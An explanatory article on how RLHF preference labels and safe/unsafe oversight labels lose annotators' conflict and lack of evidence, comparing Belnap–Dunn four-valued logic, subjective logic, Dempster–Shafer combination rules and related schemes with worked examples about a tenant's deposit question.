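# Recording Conflict and Lack of Evidence in AI Feedback Labels

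## What a feedback label records and what it leaves out

A feedback label is a recorded judgement of an AI model's output, made by a person or an AI called an annotator. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, collect many of these labels to train a model towards answers that people want and to check how good or safe the finished model is. Most labels take one of two values. The annotator marks answer A or answer B as better, or marks a single answer as safe or unsafe, correct or incorrect.

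Annotators are often less decided than their labels indicate. They may see good reasons on both sides, or have no grounds for a verdict. The label leaves this out, and how much that matters depends on how developers use the label.

### From a comparison to a reward model

The best-known use of feedback labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), one of the main reasons RLHF works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. The dataset then stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer as a preference pair. "Chosen" means only that the annotator picked that answer over the other, and both may be wrong.

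Annotation forms often collect more than a single choice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that contractors for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from strong preference for A to strong preference for B, and then, as Lambert notes, reduced it to a binary signal for training. Meta kept some of the strength of preference for Llama 2 by requiring a wider gap in scores where annotators had stronger preferences, but dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale. That is a point in favour of plain pairs, though a weak preference differs from conflicting evidence or a lack of evidence.

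When several annotators judge the same pair, their answers can be combined into a binary result, usually by majority vote, or into a percentage, as Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Under majority vote, a 3–0 result and a 2–1 result produce the same label. Majority voting is usually meant to reduce noise. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that annotators agreed on 72% of comparisons in an earlier OpenAI dataset of summaries, and that taking the most common answer of three raised agreement to 77%. Coyne argues that the right method depends on the annotators' role. If they stand in for designers who hold a single view, disagreement is error and a vote removes it. But a 60–40 split is a finding that a vote would discard if the annotators are there as evidence of what a community finds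 offensive.

Majority voting also requires enough voters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined a preference corpus with two experts per item and found that they disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking convention would have to supply the "majority" label for about half of the items. Few preference datasets keep the individual votes, so later researchers can't easily check for these disagreements.

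The pairs train a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it gives each answer a single number, its score r. Nobody supplies the right score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores to choices instead:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The difference r_A − r_B is the reward margin, d. A margin of zero means a 50% chance that an annotator prefers A. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, so the formula cannot express that both answers are excellent or that both are terrible. For a pair with the label "A", training adjusts the reward model to make this loss smaller:

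loss = −log σ(d)

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The margin is 1, and the predicted probability that A wins is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the label is "A" and 1.31 if it is "B". With the label "A", the slope of the loss at this margin is −0.27, so training widens the margin. The size of that correction depends only on the margin, so it is the same whether the annotator was certain or guessed.

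The loss for "A" also keeps falling as the margin grows. For two equally good answers, the margin stays near zero mainly because other annotators say "B" about the same pair or similar ones. With enough labels, random guesses cancel out, which is the best general reason to expect little harm from crude labels, but guesses biased in the same direction do not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples of such bias: annotators may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

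Training on every individual label, without taking a vote first, still merges contradictory judgements into one score per answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which the population's preferences are known exactly and each answer can take any score. In that case, the fitted scores behave much like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how well it does against all the others.

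The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalizes the language model for drifting too far from its starting version. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 such rounds on prompts for which they had no human labels. Any distortion in the original labels therefore carries over to new answers that no annotator has read.

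*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the separate reward model. Its method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but an answer's score is now how much higher its log-probability is under the trained model than under a frozen reference model.

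### Verdicts on single answers, and AI judges

Each oversight label applies to one output. The standard example is the label from a guard model, which screens what users ask and what chatbots reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) says that guard models typically output only "safe" or "unsafe", and that different safety policies define those two words differently. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, says that NVIDIA's NemotronGuard uses the same two labels and adds a risk category for unsafe content.

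In mathematics, the two values are usually "correct" and "incorrect". Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer. In their training data, each solution has a single label, 1 or 0, which is copied onto every token (word or piece of a word). A faulty derivation that happens to reach the right answer therefore gets a 1 on every token.

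More and more of these labels come from an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares model outputs. AI labels are much cheaper. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI one at under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. If that is right, the argument that errors cancel out is weaker for AI judges than for people. AI judges can also have few verdicts to choose from. One influential judging prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, allows only A, B or a tie, so a judge that cannot tell which answer is better still has to pick one of the three.

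### Five situations behind one label

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot, "My landlord is keeping my deposit because of a stain on the carpet. Is that allowed?" The chatbot gives two answers, and the dataset records the label "A". Any of the following could have led to that label.

1. A is clearly better. It explains when a landlord may deduct money for damage, while B talks about rent increases.
2. The answers are equal. They give the same advice in different words, but the form is a forced choice, so the annotator clicks one. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) models this as a coin toss.
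3. A wins on accuracy and B on clarity. A has the rule right, in a dense paragraph full of exceptions. B is a pleasure to read and gets a deadline wrong. The annotator sees both facts and has to weigh them, or the guidelines do the weighing. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. One person could thus label the same two answers in opposite ways, having noticed the same things about them both times.
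4. The annotators split. Two of them like A's advice to write the landlord a polite letter. The other is just as sure that B is right to recommend a formal claim. The vote is 2–1.
5. Nobody can tell. The answers cite different rules, the tenant has not said which country this is, and the annotator knows no tenancy law. A sounds more confident.

Such splits occur in real data. Gooding and Mansoor show a pair of summaries of a post about planning a road trip that split 22 votes 11–11, and another pair in which one summary got all 22. If one voter had switched sides on the first pair, a majority vote would have recorded both pairs as equally good evidence of a preference.

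A tie option does not by itself show whether annotators found the answers equal, disagreed with each other, or could not tell. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts each tie as half a vote for each side and discards pairs that come out at exactly 50–50. It therefore discards a pair that four annotators all find equal, and also a pair on which they split two against two. In the final evaluations of InstructGPT, labelers compared outputs that were untruthful or harmful in different ways. They had to mark the outputs as tied if the task did not make clear which was more likely to cause harm, so uncertainty was recorded as equality. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting feedback on video clips, likewise lets annotators who cannot decide choose "equal". Some current forms let annotators say that they cannot judge, but the option "Both bad / cannot judge" in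 *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the same label to annotators who judged both answers bad and those who could not judge.

The annotator who sees that A is accurate and B is clear has evidence for both answers, while the annotator who knows no tenancy law has evidence for neither. Four-valued logic has a separate value for each of these states. Should feedback data also have a conflict label and a no-evidence label, in addition to the verdicts and the tie? And what is lost when these states are recorded as a verdict or a tie, or the row is deleted?

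What a feedback label leaves out may well not matter much. InstructGPT learned from plain preference pairs, and evaluators preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. However, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) hypothesizes that merged labels make reward models and safety classifiers overconfident on exactly the inputs where confidence is least justified. Its evidence covers only the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts, in one dataset with one family of models.

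Gooding and Mansoor come closer to a direct test for preference data. They trained four reward models on 2,000 pairs each. The model trained on the pairs with the least agreement was the least accurate, but the one trained on a spread of agreement levels was more accurate than the one trained on the pairs with the most agreement. Contested pairs seem to be poor training data on their own, but discarding them all also seems to reduce accuracy. The experiment could not separate pairs that were contested because the answers were equal from pairs where both answers had real merits.

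### What the 2017 form kept apart

The distinction between a tie and an inability to judge dates from the start of modern RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari game players from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" if the clips looked about the same, or "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. The instructions for a pendulum that should point upwards told contractors to expect many ties, where the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells", where it had swung off the side of the screen.

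These answers had different effects on training. The database stored each comparison with a weight for either clip. A preference put all the weight on one clip and a tie put half on each. The loss then became a weighted sum:

loss = −[w_A log σ(d) + w_B log σ(−d)]

With half the weight on each side, this is 0.81 at a margin of 1 and reaches its minimum, 0.69, at a margin of 0. A tie therefore draws the two scores together. A "can't tell" answer had no effect on the scores because those comparisons never entered the database. Leaving them out is sensible if the aim is only to fit scores, but it means that nobody can use the database to count how often people couldn't tell, or to find which comparisons they couldn't judge. The instructions for the Atari games also asked contractors to keep "can't tell" answers to a minimum unless they were truly confused.

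Raters had no button for recording a conflict between criteria. For the robots, the instructions mostly resolved these conflicts in advance by ranking the criteria. Raters comparing two clips of the one-legged Hopper were told to judge movement to the right first and to consider height only if the clips were about equal on that. Such a ranking is easy to write for a hopping robot but much harder to write for advice to tenants.

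Some research on simulated robots still uses both treatments. *RIME* (2024) describes artificial teachers for testing algorithms, including an "Equal" teacher that splits the label evenly between the two options and a "Skip" teacher that skips the query. The best-known work on language models leaves out even ties. Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano and Leike, encouraged labelers to rank outputs of similar quality as tied, then dropped the ties before training the reward model. The dataset that Rafailov and colleagues defined for DPO a year later has fields only for the prompt, the preferred answer and the dispreferred answer, so it cannot record a tie.

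## Four truth values: keeping evidence for and against apart

The conflict and no-evidence labels come from a logic that the American philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed in two papers from 1977. Belnap had in mind a computer that answers questions using information entered by several people. Some of them make mistakes, so the computer may hold both a claim and its denial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), no general algorithm can detect every contradiction, so even after the information is cleaned, some will stay hidden while the computer goes on answering questions.

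In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so one hidden contradiction makes the whole store useless. Logicians call this explosion. The usual proof is named after C. I. Lewis, though William of Soissons found it in the twelfth century. Suppose the store contains both the claim that the deadline for returning a tenant's deposit is 30 days (call this p) and its negation. Let q be any unrelated claim, such as "every tenant owns a horse".

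1. p and not-p. These are the two entries.
2. p. This follows from step 1.
3. p or q. An "or" statement is true if one of its parts is true, and step 2 supplies one.
4. not-p. This also follows from step 1.
5. q. One of p and q is true (step 3), and it isn't p (step 4).

A program that applied these rules would derive both that every tenant owns a horse and that no tenant does. A logic is paraconsistent if it does not let a contradiction entail every statement.

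The weak point is step 5. J. Michael Dunn, who worked out the meaning of the four values in his 1966 dissertation, used to explain this step to students by saying that p is not the true part of "p or q". One day a student shouted that p *was* the true part, since the proof had assumed it. Dunn tells the story in a text first published in *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic* (Omori and Wansing, 2019), and concedes that the student was right. If p is both true and false, then "p or q" is true because of p, and q can still be false.

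### Two questions, four values

In classical logic, a claim that is not true is false, so it is enough to ask whether the claim is true. Belnap and Dunn ask separately whether any source has reported that the claim is true and whether any source has reported that it is false. The two answers are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

| Told true? | Told false? | Value |
|---|---|---|
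| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | both |
| no | no | neither |

"True" is therefore short for "told true and not told false". The values describe what is in the store, not how things are in the world. With feedback labels, the sources are annotators and the claim might be "this answer is safe". The value "both" is then the conflict label and "neither" is the no-evidence label. (Comparisons of two answers need more care, because "A is better" and "B is better" are not each other's denials.)

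The same two questions settle the value of a compound statement:

- "Not p" is told true if p is told false, and told false if p is told true.
- "p and q" is told true if both parts are told true, and told false if at least one part is told false.
- "p or q" is told true if at least one part is told true, and told false if both parts are told false.

"Not" therefore swaps true and false and leaves "both" and "neither" as they were. The other two rules give the tables in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values*:

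| and | true | both | neither | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | both | neither | false |
| **both** | both | both | false | false |
| **neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **false** | false | false | false | false |

| or | true | both | neither | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | true | true | true |
| **both** | true | both | true | both |
| **neither** | true | true | neither | neither |
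| **false** | true | both | neither | false |

Most entries are what one would expect, but "both and neither" evaluates to false. Suppose an answer is acceptable if it is accurate and polite. Annotators have conflicting evidence about its accuracy, and nobody has checked its politeness. "Accurate and polite" is not told true, because no source has said the answer is polite. It is told false, because some source has said the answer is inaccurate. The result is a plain "unacceptable", which no longer shows the conflict or the missing evidence. A developer who wants to keep the conflict and no-evidence labels should therefore store them for each criterion before combining the criteria.

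In *How a computer might think*, Basu (2026) changes this entry by reading "neither" as "not known yet". Somebody may still check the politeness, so "accurate and polite" also stays at "not known yet". Basu adds a fifth value, "unknowable", for claims that no further work will settle. Annotation has a similar distinction. One annotator could look up the tenancy law, while another has a question that leaves out the facts the answer depends on. With Basu's change, "p or q" no longer follows from p. If p is "both" and q is "not known yet", then "p or q" is also "not known yet".

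### The truth order and the information order

The four values can be ranked in two ways. In the truth order, "false" is at the bottom and "true" at the top, with "both" and "neither" side by side in between. "And" gives the highest value at or below each part, and "or" gives the lowest value at or above each part. In the information order, "neither" is at the bottom and "both" at the top, with "true" and "false" side by side in between. *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science* (2025) traces the four alternatives to Indian logic of the sixth century, but credits Belnap as the first to identify the two orders.

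A merged record should contain everything that any source reported and nothing else. Its value is therefore the lowest one in the information order that is at least as high as every report, which is called the join. The join of "true" and "neither" is "true", because the second source adds no evidence. The join of "true" and "false" is "both". A database can store the merged value as two bits per claim, one for evidence in favor and one for evidence against, and set each bit to 1 if any source reports that kind of evidence.

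Merging two reports about one claim is thus different from joining two claims with "and". If one annotator calls an answer safe and another calls it unsafe, the merged value is "both". The truth-order table gives "false" for "true and false", so using it to merge reports would mean that one objection always overrides any approval. Some safety teams may want that rule, but it is a decision about what to do with the evidence, and the evidence can be recorded without making that decision.

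New reports can only move a value up the information order, as *Multiple-valued Logics* explains. If an annotator withdraws a mistaken "unsafe", no further report can change "both" back to "true". The database therefore has to keep the individual reports and recompute the value from the remaining ones.

### Why a contradiction does not spread

An inference is valid in Belnap–Dunn logic if its conclusion is told true in every case where its premises are. A premise with the value "both" counts as told true, even though it is also told false. We can now rerun Lewis's proof with "both" for p, the deposit deadline, and "false" for q, the claim about horses.

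| Step | Value | Told true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. p and not-p | both | yes |
| 2. p | both | yes |
| 3. p or q | both | yes |
| 4. not-p | both | yes |
| 5. q | false | no |

The first four lines are acceptable. The last infers q from "p or q" and "not-p" by a rule called disjunctive syllogism. Here both premises are told true but the conclusion is not, so Belnap–Dunn logic does not contain the rule. The store still has contradictory entries about the deadline, but nothing about horses follows from them.

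However, disjunctive syllogism is a useful rule, and this logic loses it. Suppose a moderator knows that an answer breaks rule 1 or rule 2, and has a report that it does not break rule 1. In this logic, the moderator cannot conclude that it breaks rule 2, since there may also be a report that it breaks rule 1. Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2024), in *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, list further losses. No statement is true in every case. For example, "p or not-p" has the value "neither" when p does. Defining "if p then q" in the usual way, as "not-p or q", also means that one can no longer infer q from p and "if p then q". These losses are serious objections to using the logic for general reasoning, but they matter much less for feedback data, where a developer can use the four values and the merging rule without drawing inferences in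 the logic.

A developer can record "both" without believing that an answer can really be safe and unsafe at once. The label means that the reports disagree, and the developer can still hold that every answer either breaks the safety policy or doesn't. Dunn explicitly does not claim that any sentence is in fact both true and false, but wanted a logic that could handle the contradictory things people often assert or believe. The view that some contradictions are true is called dialetheism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing it with paraconsistency, which concerns only what follows from what.

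Philosophers disagree about whether the values describe beliefs or information received. Omori and Wansing point to an exchange on this between Didier Dubois and Belnap, who replied together with Wansing. The distinction matters for "p or not-p", which is "neither" whenever p is. An annotator who knows nothing about an answer still believes that it either breaks the policy or doesn't, so "neither" misdescribes that belief. But it accurately records the reports, because nobody has reported that the answer breaks the policy or that it doesn't.

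### One dissenter in a hundred

The main weakness of the four values is that a single report is enough to count as evidence for or against. If 99 annotators call an answer safe and one calls it unsafe, the merged value is "both", exactly as if they had split 50–50. If each annotator clicks the wrong button 1% of the time, 63% of plainly safe answers will receive at least one "unsafe" from a hundred annotators. That share rises with the number of annotators, so the conflict label becomes less informative as a developer asks more people.

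Merging also hides where a conflict came from. The result is "both" whether one annotator sees evidence on both sides or two annotators see evidence on opposite sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* discusses this problem for a central computer that collects reports from other computers that already use the four values. The central computer loses information unless it records which of the four it received, and that takes sixteen values, one for each possible set. With annotators, keeping every individual label is simpler. Even sixteen values would not record that the split was 99 to 1, which requires degrees or counts of evidence.

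### Degrees of evidence

Annotated logic replaces the two yes-or-no answers with two numbers between 0 and 1: μ for favourable evidence and λ for unfavourable evidence. It then calculates

certainty = μ − λ
contradiction = μ + λ − 1

Certainty runs from −1 (false) to 1 (true). Contradiction runs from −1 (no evidence) to 1 (full evidence on both sides). Belnap's four values are the corners of the square: (1, 0) is true, (0, 1) is false, (1, 1) is both and (0, 0) is neither.

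If μ and λ are vote shares from a two-way forced choice, the formula for contradiction can never detect a conflict, because the shares always add up to 1 and the result is always zero. With 99 votes for "safe" and one for "unsafe", μ is 0.99 and λ is 0.01, so the certainty is 0.98 and the one dissenting vote hardly matters. The contradiction is zero in this case, and it is also zero for a 50–50 split.

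Asking two separate questions distinguishes conflicting evidence from too little evidence. Suppose 90% of annotators see a reason to call an answer safe and 80% see a reason to call it unsafe. The certainty is 0.1 and the contradiction is 0.7. If the figures are 20% and 10%, the certainty is still 0.1, but the contradiction is −0.7, which indicates too little evidence.

Nakamura, Drummond and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Evidence Sources in Paraconsistent Logic*, show that applications of annotated logic have mostly made the same mistake as the vote shares. These applications, which include the detection of Alzheimer's disease, measure μ, set λ to 1 − μ, and then combine several sources. Nakamura and colleagues prove that the sign of the contradiction then depends on the method of combination and not on the data. Take one source with (0.9, 0.1) and another with (0.2, 0.8):

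| Method of combination | Result (μ, λ) | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Lower μ and lower λ | (0.2, 0.1) | −0.7 |
| Higher μ and higher λ | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.7 |
| Lower μ and higher λ | (0.2, 0.8) | 0 |

The first method is the usual one in applications, and it turns a sharp disagreement into an apparent lack of evidence. In the first two rows, the size of the result is just the gap between the sources, 0.9 − 0.2. Nakamura and colleagues object that disagreement between sources differs from conflict in the evidence. They propose calculating μ and λ from separate data. In their example, exam results count in favour of the claim that a student has met a course's goals, and poor participation counts against it. The proof is general, but they tested the proposal only on simulated students.

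Even two separate questions lose something if a developer keeps only the averages. Bílková and colleagues describe a finer version, which divides the total probability into four parts: pure belief, pure disbelief, conflict and uncertainty. The favourable share μ is then belief plus conflict, and the unfavourable share λ is disbelief plus conflict. Since the four parts add up to 1, a little algebra gives

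μ + λ − 1 = conflict − uncertainty

Conflict and lack of evidence can cancel out. If half of the annotators see strong evidence on both sides and the other half see none, μ and λ are both 0.5 and the contradiction is zero. The values are the same if half see only reasons to call the answer safe and half see only reasons to call it unsafe. Storing all four shares distinguishes these cases.

### Counting the evidence

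Degrees do not show how much evidence there is. One vote on each side and fifty votes on each side both give shares of 0.5. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, starts from counts instead. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it,

belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The three add up to 1. The 2 is a convention for claims with two possible answers, and it sets how quickly evidence reduces the uncertainty. If both answers were equally likely at the start, the expected probability that the claim is true is the belief plus half of the uncertainty.

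In *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, Hu and Khan (2021) distinguish vacuity, which is uncertainty from a lack of evidence, from dissonance, which is uncertainty from conflicting evidence. Vacuity is the third formula. For two possible answers, their formula for dissonance reduces to twice the smaller of belief and disbelief.

| Evidence for–against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty (vacuity) | Dissonance | Expected probability |
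|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1–1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50–50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 99–1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The first three rows have the same expected probability, so a dataset that stores only a probability cannot distinguish them, even though their uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.5 to about 0.02. In the last row, a single dissenter no longer produces a conflict.

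Hu and Khan give a similar example with a classifier for restaurant reviews. One sentence calls a restaurant bad but its food acceptable for the price. The other, "Deep learning is data hungry", is not about a restaurant. A well-calibrated classifier gives both sentences a probability of 0.5 of being positive, the first because the evidence conflicts and the second because there is none. (Hu and Khan write these cases as (50, 50) and (1, 1), where each number is a count plus one, so (1, 1) means no evidence.) Ordinary labels were not enough to teach a model the difference, so Hu and Khan also trained it on unrelated texts and artificially distorted examples, with a loss that rewarded high vacuity on them. With that training, their method detected out-of-place texts better than the alternatives they tried.

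The formulas need counts of evidence, but a dataset usually records only which answers people clicked. Suppose a hundred people who know no tenancy law have to say whether a legal claim is correct, and their guesses split 50–50. The formulas then give an uncertainty of 0.02 and a dissonance of 0.98, which indicates strong conflict even though there was no evidence. No later calculation can fix this, because the form didn't let people answer "I can't tell". Subjective logic can also give too low an uncertainty when fifty annotators all relied on the same web page, because it counts their answers as fifty pieces of evidence.

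*Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) applies subjective logic to annotators' labels, treating each label as an opinion. If an annotator was unsure, the method first moves part of their belief to uncertainty, so a label of "unsafe" with an uncertainty of 0.3 has a belief of 0.7. It then discounts the opinion for the annotator's reliability. With a reliability of 0.8, the belief in this example falls to 0.56 and the uncertainty rises to 0.44. Finally, it merges the opinions about the same item, and each added opinion lowers the uncertainty. If two annotators contradict each other, each with a belief of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, the merged opinion is one third "safe", one third "unsafe" and one third uncertain. A neural network then learns to predict the merged opinion.

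No real dataset contained everything the method can use, so Vasilakes and colleagues first generated labels from ten artificial annotators. When they varied the annotators' reliability, the merged opinions recovered the true label with an average F1 score of 0.80 (F1 measures accuracy, and 1 is perfect). Majority voting and plain vote shares both scored 0.60. Much of that advantage came from knowing which annotators were reliable. Once the researchers removed the unreliable ones, merged opinions scored 0.87 and the other two methods scored 0.84.

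The method's results on four real datasets were mixed. On sentences from medical abstracts, it did best among the methods trained on annotators' labels, scoring 0.757 against 0.749 for majority voting. On pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other, it scored 0.588 and majority voting 0.605. On a dataset of images, the only one that recorded how confident the annotators were, it scored 0.649, slightly below the 0.661 of ordinary training on averaged labels.

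These experiments hardly test whether it helps to record a lack of evidence. Without data on confidence or reliability, Vasilakes and colleagues set each annotator's uncertainty to zero, so the merged opinion equals the vote shares. One vote on each side again looks the same as fifty on each side, although the count formulas distinguish the two cases. For most existing feedback data, switching to this encoding would therefore change little unless developers also changed what they ask annotators.

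### Rules that merge conflict with ignorance

Some theories of evidence begin with conflict and ignorance as separate states and then lose the distinction when they combine sources. Dempster–Shafer theory gives each source one unit of "mass" to distribute. A source can put mass on "safe", on "unsafe", or on the whole set of options, which means "one of these, but I don't know which". Suppose source 1 puts 0.9 on "safe" and source 2 puts 0.9 on "unsafe", and each leaves 0.1 on ignorance. One multiplies the masses and sorts the products:

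- safe: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- unsafe: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- ignorance: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- conflict, where one source points to "safe" and the other to "unsafe": 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The theories treat the 0.81 differently. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 0.19 so that it adds up to 1 again. Yager's 1987 rule adds the 0.81 to ignorance. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2022) mentions an earlier proposal to leave it as mass on the empty set.

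| Rule | Safe | Unsafe | Ignorance | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 | discarded |
| Yager | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | added to ignorance |
| Conflict kept | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Dempster's result is almost the same as if the two sources had agreed that the odds were even. If both put 0.4 on each verdict, the rule gives 0.47 to each and leaves 0.06 uncommitted. With more than two options, the rule can go badly wrong. If one source puts 0.99 on "hate speech" and 0.01 on "spam", and another puts 0.99 on "satire" and 0.01 on "spam", the only option both support is "spam". Dempster's rule therefore gives "spam" a mass of 1, making it certain, although both sources thought it very unlikely.

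Yager's rule avoids that false certainty but does not distinguish conflict from ignorance. Suppose the first two sources had each put 0.1 on their verdict and 0.9 on ignorance. Yager's rule would give 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82, the same result as for the two confident sources. A reader of the merged record could not tell whether to look for more evidence or to settle a dispute.

Yager's rule still has a practical advantage. Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, points out that the division in Dempster's rule makes training unstable. A neural network learns from gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number affects another. Under Dempster's rule, the largest gradient grows from 1.33 when the conflict is 0.25 to about 5,000 when it is 0.9998, while under Yager's rule it never exceeds 1.

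Sulc trained image classifiers with each rule on ordinary hard labels, then compared their ignorance with the disagreement among about 50 people per image. The correlation was 0.278 with Yager's rule and 0.263 with Dempster's, so they ranked the images about equally well. But on the tenth of images that people disagreed about most, the ignorance averaged 0.044 with Yager's rule and only 0.005 with Dempster's. On a language task, an ordinary measure of uncertainty did slightly better than Yager's ignorance (0.390 against 0.346). All these figures come from a single training run. The comparison also confuses lack of evidence with conflict, since Sulc reads the ignorance mass as "I do not know" but checks it against how much people disagree. Sulc notes that Yager's formula adds the mass that neither source committed to the mass on which they conflict, and that the two can be read separately.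 A developer who used this rule could store both.

### The neutrosophic proposal for alignment

One proposal would build the distinction into the training of AI models. It uses neutrosophic logic, which the mathematician Florentin Smarandache introduced in the late 1990s. This logic gives each claim separate degrees of truth (T), indeterminacy (I) and falsity (F), which need not add up to 1. In *(T, I, N, F) Neutrosophic Weak and Strong Paraconsistency*, Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez (2026) add a fourth degree, N, for neutrality. They treat T + F > 1 as the sign of a real conflict of values and a high I as a sign of ignorance. They argue that RLHF and DPO compress people's conflicting values into a single ranking, and they want to replace the single reward score with T, I and F.

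In this design, the system first evaluates an answer against each written principle for the model's behaviour and combines the evaluations by taking the highest T, the average I and the highest F. When it has to act, it calculates T − F − ΩI for each affected community, where Ω is that community's aversion to indeterminacy. The action may go ahead if no community's result is below zero. If every possible action fails for at least one community, the system refers the decision to people and names the community that objects.

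Both steps bring back problems from earlier in this section. The first step takes the highest T and the highest F, so a single principle against an answer produces a conflict even if 99 are for it, as in Belnap's logic. The second step subtracts F from T. A community with strong evidence on both sides, such as 0.9 and 0.9 with no indeterminacy, scores zero, and the action goes ahead. Weak evidence on both sides, such as 0.1 and 0.1, also gives zero, so the decision rule loses the conflict that the three degrees were meant to preserve.

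Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez ran no new experiments for the paper and did not train a model with such a reward. They summarise companion studies in which researchers asked language models to state T, I and F for various statements. The three values added up to more than 1 for paradoxes and ethical dilemmas, but almost never for obvious truths. They acknowledge that the studies used only tens of prompts for each phenomenon, that no independent group has replicated them, and that no human raters have checked the results. When three models judged the same answers, the rate of reported conflict varied about threefold. The paper appeared in *Neutrosophic Sets and Systems*, a specialist journal from Smarandache's university, and the two researchers say that their philosophical claims still need scrutiny from outside the neutrosophic community.

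## Why a tie, a conflict and a blank are different comparisons

The four values apply to a single claim, such as "this answer is safe". A comparison of two answers, A and B, contains two claims: "A is at least as good as B" and "B is at least as good as A". If both are true, the answers are equally good. If only the first is true, A is better. If both are false, the answers are incomparable, which can happen when each has a serious fault that the other lacks.

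With only "true" and "false" available, there are no other possibilities, so there are three relations if "A is better" and "B is better" count as one relation read in two directions. A form with buttons for A, B and "tie" cannot record the third relation, incomparability. Reward model scores cannot record it either, because two numbers are always equal or one is larger than the other.

### From sixteen combinations to ten relations

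Tsoukiàs and Vincke (1995), in *A new axiomatic foundation of the partial comparability theory*, let each of the two claims take any of Belnap's four values, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. In four of these, both claims have the same value. The other twelve form six mirror-image pairs, such as "true, false" and "false, true", which turn into each other when A and B swap places. That leaves 4 + 6 = 10 relations. For n truth values, the same count gives

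n + (n² − n)/2 = n(n + 1)/2

which is 3 for two values and 10 for four. Tsoukiàs and Vincke prove that no scheme can have more relations than this if the relations cover every case, never overlap and depend only on the values of the two claims about that pair.

The examples below all concern the tenant whose landlord is keeping the deposit.

| A at least as good? | B at least as good? | Relation | Example |
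|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | equally good | A and B give the same advice in different words. |
| true | false | A is better | A explains deductions for damage; B discusses rent increases. |
| false | false | incomparable | A has the rule right but is unreadable; B is readable but gets the deadline wrong. |
| both | both | conflicting evidence | One lawyer finds the answers equally sound; another finds a different serious error in each. |
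| neither | neither | no evidence | A and B cite different rules, and nobody has checked either. |
| true | both | A is better or equal; evidence conflicts | A is B plus a harmless tip, which one lawyer calls useful and another irrelevant. |
| true | neither | A is better or equal; information is missing | A is B plus a harmless tip, and nobody knows whether it applies in this country. |
| both | false | A is better or incomparable; evidence conflicts | Only A has the deadline right, but lawyers disagree about whether it makes a different serious error. |
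| neither | false | A is better or incomparable; information is missing | Only A has the deadline right, but nobody has checked the rest of A. |
| both | neither | conflict one way, no evidence the other | Lawyers disagree about whether A is as good as B, and nobody has considered the reverse. |

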